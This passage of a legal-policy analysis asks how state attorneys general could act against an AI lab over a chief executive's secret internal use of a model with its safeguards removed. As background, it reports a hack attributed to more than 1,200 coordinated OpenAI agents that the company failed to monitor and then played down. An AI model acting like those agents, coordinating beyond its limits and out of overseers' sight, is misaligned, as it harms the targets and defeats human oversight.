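California may not need to share the report. It could use the report to write a precise subpoena for the access logs, then share the logs under its investigative statute with states that promise confidentiality. Those states would have the proof without the employee's name. This plan's weakness is that it depends on the company to comply with the subpoena, and California says that OpenAI largely failed to comply with the one it received in September.

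California also has a practical reason to want help. Its Department of Justice expected SB 53 to require eight more staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators it could not absorb the cost, according to the California Senate Rules Committee.

Lawyers can normally keep their own analysis and interview notes from the other side, but they may lose that right if they show that material to outsiders. Courts make an exception for parties who share a legal interest, such as two states investigating the same company. AGs usually sign a written common-interest agreement before they exchange anything sensitive. Each office typically promises to use the material only for the investigation, to tell the state that supplied it if anyone asks for a copy, and to resist the request. An office that leaves the coalition is still bound by its promises about what it has already seen.

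Such an agreement would cover California's notes of its interview with the employee and an expert's analysis of the logs. It would not make the logs themselves privileged, because they are the company's ordinary business records. Their secrecy depends on the rules for investigative files, which vary by state.

An agreement between offices also can't override a public-records law. Many of these laws let an AG withhold files while an investigation is open, but that protection may end when the case closes. Florida's constitution gives people a right to see public records, and only the state legislature can create exceptions, so Florida's AG can't create one by signing an agreement with California.

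SB 53 exempts employees' reports only from California's records law. The Illinois General Assembly tried to exempt such reports from its own state's records law in its frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It covers reports that employees make "under Section 30," which is about something else, while the protections for employees are in Section 20. A judge would probably correct the error, but an employee would be right to worry about it.

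Records laws usually also exempt trade secrets, which could keep the logs from becoming public. That exemption would protect the company's secrets more than the employee's identity. A memo that mentions "a member of the safety team" might be enough to identify the employee.

### False statements to consumers

If the logs reach the AGs of New York, Illinois and Texas, the obvious claim is that the company deceived the public by saying it followed its framework.

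In most states an AG can sue over a deceptive statement without proving that anyone lost money or even believed it. The state must still show that the statement was false, that the company made it in the course of business, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision.

The logs could prove that the statement was false and when it became false. If the company published the statement in March and the chief executive first used the model in June, the statement was true until June. The state would then point out that the company left it on its website after its most senior officer knew it was no longer true.

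Materiality is the hardest part to prove, since few customers read a lab's framework and none could buy this model. The company could also argue that it published the framework because California required it to, and that a legal disclosure is different from an advertisement. An AG should therefore look for cases where the company repeated the promise to paying customers. Before signing a contract, a bank or hospital might well have asked who inside the lab could switch off a model's safeguards, and a false answer would make a much stronger case than a false sentence on a website.

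Many states also ban unfair practices, which need not involve a lie. Under a common test, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The chief executive's use of the model might endanger many people, but few of them would be in danger as consumers. If he used it to attack a power grid, the victims would include people who had never heard of the company.

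New York recently made this harder. Its general consumer law had let the AG rely on substantial injury to people who were not consumers. A 2026 bill removed that provision, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8811* records that the governor signed it on March 27. Unless the public interest requires immediate action, the bill also gives businesses ten calendar days instead of five business days to respond to a notice from the AG, which is enough time to delete logs.

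Chatbot cases don't have these difficulties. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government. The company's service has more than 20 million monthly users. Kentucky alleges that the company assured parents the service was safe for minors, which would matter to a parent deciding whether to let a child use it. It also alleges that some chatbots carried labels such as "psychologist" or "doctor." The complaint describes the suicides of two children, aged 13 and 14, and a case in which a child mentioned wanting to commit suicide about 50 times without anyone alerting her parents.

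Kentucky still has to prove that the chatbots contributed to the harm, and the company can dispute that. But nobody will ask whether the statements mattered to customers or whether the product reached Kentucky, which would be the two main arguments in the invented case.

### Public nuisance

Public nuisance would be a harder claim for another state than it is for California in its case against OpenAI, because California's case at least starts from a real attack on another company. The hypothetical chief executive has used a model in private, with no known effects outside the company.

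Courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they usually require proof that harm is very likely. A small chance of an enormous disaster may be a good reason to worry, but it is unlikely to meet that standard. An expert would have to testify about what the model could do without its safeguards and persuade a judge that one person's use of it threatened people in a state such as Ohio.

Some judges have been wary of nuisance claims even when thousands of people had died. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. Courts elsewhere have been more receptive, and opioid litigation as a whole produced very large settlements. But in those cases the states could count overdoses and add up what they had spent on treatment.

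The nuisance claim would look quite different if the logs showed that the chief executive had directed the model at outside computer systems. So an AG considering the claim first needs to find out what the chief executive used the model for.

### Charity law and competition law

Charity law fits the chief executive's conduct well. People who run a charity may not use its property for their own benefit, and an attorney general can sue them if they do. The private use is enough to break the law, so the state doesn't have to identify anyone who was misled or harmed.

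New York's case against the National Rifle Association shows how severe the consequences can be for an organization's leader. In 2024 a jury found that the association's longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money, and ordered him to repay about $4.35 million. A judge later barred him from holding a paid position there for ten years. Personal liability and removal from office would worry a chief executive far more than SB 53's penalty, which the company would pay.

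The state would have to prove that the model belonged to a charity and that the state had authority over that charity. New York could sue the National Rifle Association, although its headquarters were in Virginia, because the association was chartered in New York. For an AI lab with a nonprofit parent, the states with authority are probably the one where the parent is incorporated and the one where it keeps most of its assets, as with Delaware and California in OpenAI's restructuring, so thirty other AGs would have little to add. The company might reply that the model belonged to a for-profit subsidiary and that the charity owned only shares.

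An executive at an ordinary company also has a duty not to exploit the company's property, but the board and shareholders enforce that duty, not the AG. The same is largely true of public benefit corporations, a form several AI labs have chosen. Directors of these corporations must consider the public as well as profit. Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that obligation and gives its AG no special role.

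Antitrust law is a much worse fit. AGs can enforce federal and state antitrust laws, and coalitions often do, but these laws protect competition. An AG would have to show that the company either conspired with someone outside it or used improper means to gain or keep a monopoly. The chief executive can't conspire with his own company, because the law generally treats them as one actor, and a powerful firm does not break antitrust law merely by breaking its own safety rules.

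The hardest element to prove would be harm to competition. The employee would need evidence that the chief executive had used the model to harm competition, perhaps by breaking into rivals' systems or coordinating prices with them. An AG could act on price-fixing before it had any victims, since it is illegal whether or not it succeeds. The facts of the invented case do not support an antitrust claim.

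### Investors

Once a company sells shares, its statements about safety also reach investors. Federal law limits states' power to review a listed company's share offering in advance, but still lets them sue over fraud.

New York's Martin Act is the most powerful state law on this subject. It allows the state's AG to bring a civil case without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on the false statement. The AG must still prove that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.

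Materiality should be easier to prove for investors than for consumers. A chatbot subscriber may not care how the chief executive behaves, but a prospective investor probably does, because a scandal could force him out, delay the next model and bring in regulators. The company might respond that its prospectus warned that employees could break its safety rules, but that warning could itself be misleading if the chief executive had already broken them and knew it.

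ExxonMobil's victory over New York in 2019 is a reason for some caution, though. The state had accused the company of describing one method of estimating the future costs of climate regulation to investors while using another internally, which resembles a gap between an AI company's published framework and its secret practice. After a trial, a judge ruled that New York had not proved any material misstatement, even though the state had investigated for years and had millions of pages of documents.

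An AI lab's investors might also care less about the secret use than expected. If they learned about it and the share price barely moved, the company would cite the price as evidence that the use was unimportant.

Even so, this is probably the best claim for a state other than California if the company has sold shares, because it requires neither users nor injuries. It also covers a fall in the value of shares, which the frontier AI laws in California and New York both exclude from their definitions of catastrophic damage.

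### New York's frontier AI law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act looks like the closest match to SB 53, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the invented chief executive stopped using the model before the law takes effect, New York probably could not act under it.

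The amendments brought the Act close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compares the two laws. They set the same thresholds for revenue and computing power, and both punish large companies that break their published frameworks or lie about following them. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York also lets its Department of Financial Services write detailed rules.

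California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" topics such as the risks of internal use. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. This small difference could matter in the invented case, because under New York's wording a company that had promised only "appropriate controls" might have to say what they were. An AG could then show more easily that the chief executive had evaded them.

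New York would have to prove a connection to the state, because the Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. It would not have to show that there was a user, a victim or a customer who read the framework. The Act says a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so an unreleased model usually hasn't been deployed. If engineers in San Francisco built such a model and the chief executive used it there, New York might have no case.

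The access logs could be decisive on this point. If they showed that he used the model from a hotel in Manhattan, or that it ran partly on servers in New York, the AG could argue that the model was operating in the state. The AG could also focus on the false statement, since the framework also covers the company's released models, which New Yorkers use. The company would answer that the statement was true of every model the Act covers. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

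On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She has chosen its leader and is hiring staff, so within about a year New York may have people who can read a model's access logs.

But the Act does not protect an employee who brings James those logs. Legislators removed its whistleblower protections before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees, like other members of the public, will be able to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Financial Services, but the chief executive's secret use is not one. An employee in the company's New York office might be able to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, though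 one in San Francisco probably could not.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Two other states have passed laws that protect employees of frontier AI companies.

| State | Law takes effect | Protects a report to the state's own AG? | Maximum penalty if a company breaks its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Yes, from covered employees | $1 million per violation |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Probably, through its general whistleblower law | None |
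| New York | January 2027 | Not in the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Yes, from covered employees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; framework required from January 2028 |

Connecticut's law is useful to an employee but gives the AG few violations to charge. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars any frontier developer that does business in the state from adopting rules or contracts that would punish employees for reports covered by the general whistleblower law. The AG can seek a court order, which stays in force during an appeal, and recover the cost of expert witnesses. But the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't require companies to have a framework, and the chief executive's use of the model would not violate the law.

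Connecticut's general law protects reports to a "public body," which Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) defines to include public agencies. Legislators added federal agencies to the definition in 1985, according to LegalFix's *Section 31-51m*. This suggests that the term does not automatically cover other governments, so the law may not protect a report to California's attorney general.

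Illinois copied California's protections almost word for word but named its own AG and emergency management agency as the recipients of reports. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Nothing in its text limits the protection to employees who work in Illinois, so an employee in San Francisco could claim to be covered by both states' laws and report to both AGs. A California employer would surely dispute that Illinois can regulate how it treats its staff in California.

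The employee would also have a weaker remedy in Illinois. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only California's frontier AI law expressly lets covered employees sue over retaliation. The Illinois Act states that it creates no private right to sue.

New York's law is generally limited to models that operate in the state, a limit Illinois did not adopt. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws of all three states, as written, cover any developer whose models their residents can use. That would include nearly every major lab in the world. Even if a developer is covered, New York's attorney general would still have to connect the particular model to the state.

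Even combined, the penalties under these laws are small for a large company. For the three violations in the earlier example, the company could by 2028 owe up to $3 million in California. It could also owe up to $7 million each in New York and Illinois, if judges there counted the second and third violations as later ones. The total of $17 million is almost six times what California could collect alone, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three hours. Illinois AG Kwame Raoul said when the governor signed the bill that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough," according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

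Illinois may contribute more by finding evidence than by imposing penalties. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the state's framework rules. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can see whatever materials are reasonably necessary, which ought to include access logs. The company must send the audit report to the AG, though it may first redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. An auditor who asked for the right logs could discover the chief executive's secret use even if no employee had reported it. Illinois could then offer that evidence to California.

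## Whether a coalition would hold together

Even if several states had the evidence and a law that fits it, their AGs would have to agree to bring a case and then stay in it, perhaps for five years. AGs of both parties have repeatedly signed letters about chatbots and children, but they are much less certain to unite over what a chief executive did inside a lab.

### Agreement on children, division over the hack

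The table lists the main joint actions on AI since 2025. Sizes include the AGs of territories and the District of Columbia.

| Date | Joint action | AGs | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Letter to House leaders against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | 37 | Both |
| August 2025 | Letter to AI companies on chatbots and children | 44 | Both |
| November 2025 | Letter to Congress against preemption | 36 | Both |
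| December 2025 | Letter to AI companies on sycophancy, delusions and children | 42 | Both |
| January 2026 | Letter to xAI on sexual images | 35 | Both |
| June 2026 | Investigation of OpenAI, mainly over harm to users | Not public | Not public |
| August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI on the Hugging Face hack | 15 | Republican |
| September 2026 | Letter to Congress on AI safety after the hack | 26 | One Republican |
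| October 2026 | Coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, mainly over children | 8 | Seven Republicans, one Democrat |

The count for the first letter comes from State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs*.

Every action that more than 30 attorneys general joined either concerned harm to the users and victims of chatbots or image generators, or defended the states' own powers. Those coalitions drew heavily from both parties. For example, Republicans held the office in about 21 of the 38 states that signed the December 2025 letter.

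AGs responded to the Hugging Face hack in two groups, divided almost entirely by party. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the AGs who wrote to OpenAI in August were all Republicans. Seven weeks later, 26 AGs wrote to Congress about the same hack, and Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican among them. Oklahoma is also the only state on both letters, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). Together, the two letters had signatures from 38 states, the same number as the December letter about chatbots. AGs were about as interested in the hack as in sycophancy, but they didn't act on it together.

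The two groups agreed on much of what had gone wrong. The Republicans complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was secure. The mostly Democratic group complained that the company had failed to monitor agents whose abilities it knew, and also accused it of playing down the hack. OpenAI at first described a few agents pursuing a narrow goal, but outside researchers later found that more than 1,200 had been working together as early as May.

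The disagreement was probably more about federal politics than about OpenAI. The Republicans wrote to the company, while the other group asked Congress for regulation that the Trump administration had so far rejected. William Tong, Connecticut's Democratic AG, used the occasion to call the president "worse than useless." Few Republican AGs would want to be associated with that remark. Plaintiffs suing a company don't have to agree about the president, which may be why Arizona's Democratic AG could sue OpenAI in October alongside seven Republicans.

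Child safety is also an easier issue for Republicans because it does not put them at odds with the president. In December 2025, Trump told his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI laws but spare child safety protections. He made no exception for laws about catastrophic risk.

Some signs suggest that both parties would take an insider's warning seriously. In August the Republicans told OpenAI to leave its whistleblowers alone, and in mid-September New York's Democratic AG, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal.

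But the AGs risked very little by making these statements. A harder case came soon afterwards, when OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside safety evaluators. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, one of them had been the company's contact with two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, during OpenAI's reviews of the hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. The Republicans' demand may not have covered them, since they went to evaluators rather than an authority, and SB 53 would probably not have protected them either. Still, AGs who meant what they wrote in August would want to know what the three had shared and why.

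AGs may also hesitate to act on a warning about a named chief executive, who may have donated to their party or be a frequent guest at the White House. They can criticize a chatbot without offending anyone they depend on. The January letter to xAI is mildly reassuring, because Republicans signed it even though Elon Musk, who runs the company, had been one of their party's largest donors. However, the letter concerned sexual images, which hardly any AG would defend. In the invented case, the AGs would have to confront a powerful person over the breach of an internal rule.

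### What the AGs asked of Congress

The November 2025 letter shows how easily AGs unite to defend their own authority. Two Republicans, from New Hampshire and Utah, and two Democrats, from New York and North Carolina, led it. *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (Reuters, 2025) reports that they opposed a plan to add preemption to the annual defense bill and warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated. It counts 35 states and the District of Columbia, but the list published by the California Attorney General's Office has 32 states, the District and three territories. Republicans held the office in 11 of the 32.

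None of those 11 signed the September 2026 letter, although it opposed preemption too. Six of them (Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Utah) had also signed the Republicans' letter to OpenAI. Their AGs had therefore objected to both preemption and OpenAI's conduct, but did not join a letter that combined the two objections. They may have disliked its call for federal regulation or its other signatories, or they may not have been asked to sign.

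Some reports attribute the September letter to 23 states. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives that number, but its list has 24 states, counting New York, which led the group. The District of Columbia and American Samoa bring the total to 26 AGs.

They asked Congress for a good deal, as Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) sets out:

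- federal oversight of safety testing, with experts in charge and consistent benchmarks
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- experienced safety leaders who can make critical decisions without regard to profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- a ban on preemption, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections.

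The third request is closest to the hypothetical case, but it concerns a company that neglects safety for money. A chief executive who uses a model for private ends might also be putting the company's profits at risk.

The AGs also wrote that they were using existing state laws against the labs, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters." A skeptic could fairly take this to mean that 26 AGs, including California's, doubt they can control the labs by themselves. OpenAI's lawyers might quote it to a judge as a reason to leave the subject to Congress.

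The AGs were right to ask Congress for help with prevention. An AG usually sues after something has gone wrong, none has the staff to test every frontier model before release, and a state cannot negotiate with China over the pace of development. But punishing a company that secretly broke its own rules is a much smaller task, and state law already provides for it. Arizona and California, two of the signatories, sued OpenAI within eight weeks of writing to Congress, so they evidently did not think state lawsuits were pointless. The AGs were also lobbying for a new law, which gave them a reason to stress the limits of existing ones.

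Even close allies disagreed about how much state power to give up. Colorado did not sign the November 2025 letter. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, its Democratic AG wrote that it would be "appropriate" for Congress to preempt state regulation if the federal law were robust and state AGs could enforce it. Yet Weiser signed the September letter, in which AGs asked Congress not to preempt state laws at all. A serious federal bill could reopen that disagreement.

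Attorneys general from both parties still work together on protecting children. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, a page about the November 2025 letter, also lists an announcement from November 4, 2026, when 45 AGs pressed Congress to protect children online. That was six weeks after the parties split over the hack.

### How coalitions come apart

The best-documented split in a technology case happened in the antitrust suit against Microsoft. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued the company in May 1998, alongside the US Justice Department, for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. South Carolina withdrew that December, and New Mexico settled in July 2001. By then an appeals court had upheld the central finding that Microsoft broke the law, but had thrown out an order to break up the company. The Justice Department, under a new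 president, decided not to ask for another breakup order.

In November 2001 the Justice Department agreed to a settlement with Microsoft. Nine of the remaining 18 states accepted it, including New York and Illinois. The other nine, including California, Connecticut and Massachusetts, thought it too weak and joined the District of Columbia in seeking stronger terms at a separate hearing. Among other things, they wanted Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its bundled programs. A year later the judge largely approved the settlement and rejected most of their demands. Massachusetts kept going after the others had given up, and lost its appeal in 2004.

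Each side of the split included both Republicans and Democrats. The states disagreed about how strict the terms should be once they had proved their case, and AGs could easily have the same disagreement about an AI lab. Some would accept a payment and a promise to follow the framework, while others would insist on an outside expert with access to the logs. If half the coalition accepted the weaker terms, the company could tell a judge that this showed the terms were adequate.

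Refusing a settlement can also benefit a state, as it did for Texas and New Mexico against Meta, but both had strong cases of their own. An AG whose only claim is based on a false statement that few consumers read would take a much bigger risk by refusing to settle.

A company can try to divide a coalition by settling with some of its states first. More than a dozen states sued in 2019 to stop the mobile carrier T-Mobile from merging with Sprint. Mississippi, Colorado, Nevada and Texas then dropped out in return for promises that included jobs or better wireless service in their own states. The remaining 13 states and the District of Columbia went to trial that December and lost in February 2020. The four departures gave the company useful headlines just before the trial, but they probably didn't decide the case, because the judge had his own reasons for thinking the merger would not harm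 competition.

An AI lab could make similar offers, such as a new office or research money for a state university. In the invented case, most states would have weak claims and no injured residents, so their AGs might readily accept. California would be the hardest member to buy off, since it has the strongest claim and the employee's report. Members could discourage early departures by agreeing that any state settling first would get no better terms than the rest, but each AG would remain free to leave.

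Filing separately, as the eight states did against OpenAI in October 2026, divides a coalition less than it appears to, because the states can still coordinate. But it lets the company study which judges are sympathetic and settle with the states that worry it most.

**Elections.** A state's position can change when a new AG takes office. Virginia, under the Republican Jason Miyares, did not sign the November 2025 letter against preemption. Jay Jones, a Democrat, defeated him that month, and Virginia signed the letter to Congress in September 2026. Four of the 15 Republicans who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 ran for governor or the US Senate that year, so Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas will have new AGs in January 2027. One of the four is Drummond, the only AG to have signed both letters about the hack.

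A new AG would inherit a filed lawsuit, along with the lawyers who have worked on it, and dropping it would attract attention. An investigation the public has never heard of is much easier to abandon. Keeping an insider's report secret protects the employee and the evidence, but it also lets an incoming AG close the file without explaining why.

### Washington's influence on joint cases

Federal officials have spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to limit state regulation of AI. They have mostly targeted laws written specifically for AI, such as SB 53, and left alone the general consumer protection laws that most coalitions rely on.

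President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Inside Investigator reported that he had forbidden states to regulate AI, but a president cannot cancel a state's law by order. Only Congress, a court or a federal agency acting under a law that Congress passed can displace it. The text, published in White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead told federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

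- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
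- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

SB 53 is an obvious candidate for the list because it requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. A grant condition could also affect a coalition directly. If New York or Illinois promised not to enforce its frontier AI law while receiving federal money, it could not bring a claim under that law, even if it had the access logs. A state without a frontier AI law would have no such claim to give up.

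Trump did not mention general consumer protection laws. The order does not define "State AI laws," so the task force could argue that a lawsuit over an AI company's safety promises is in effect AI regulation. But a law against deceiving the public applies to car dealers as well as AI labs, which makes it much harder to challenge.

Congress has been more reluctant than the president to preempt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban from the budget bill, and negotiators deleted a similar provision from the defense bill that December, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the White House and members of Congress were discussing preempting some state AI laws in return for support on child safety legislation.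 Such a deal could divide the AGs who have so far opposed preemption together, since some care far more about children's online safety than about frontier models.

Two more ambitious drafts followed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page House draft on June 4. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," and state AGs would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. Safety groups objected, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called preemption a "generational mistake," as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

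For the invented case, though, the House draft might be better than SB 53. A company could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the chief executive's breach lasted 180 days, the maximum would be $180 million, 60 times what California could get for three violations under SB 53. And if the final wording let every state's AG enforce the federal standards, all of them would have the same claim, which a coalition on frontier AI now lacks. Much would depend on the details, including whether the federal whistleblower protection covered a report to any state's AG.

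In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law when the 26 AGs wrote to Congress later that month.

If Congress or a court removed SB 53 without a replacement, California's general laws would survive but be less useful against the invented company. The claim that the company deceived the public depends on its published framework. Without SB 53, the company could withdraw the framework and promise nothing, leaving no future false statement to sue over. California could no longer use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice in a UCL claim. The employee would also lose the protection written for frontier AI staff and have to rely on the state's older whistleblower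 statute, which has a gap for trade secrets.

The Federal Trade Commission could help a coalition or weaken it. At the end of September 2026, news reports indicated that the agency was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at almost the same time. The agency could help by sharing what it finds with the states. A quick and lenient federal settlement would not prevent the states from suing, but some would probably accept it and leave the coalition, as some did in the Microsoft case.
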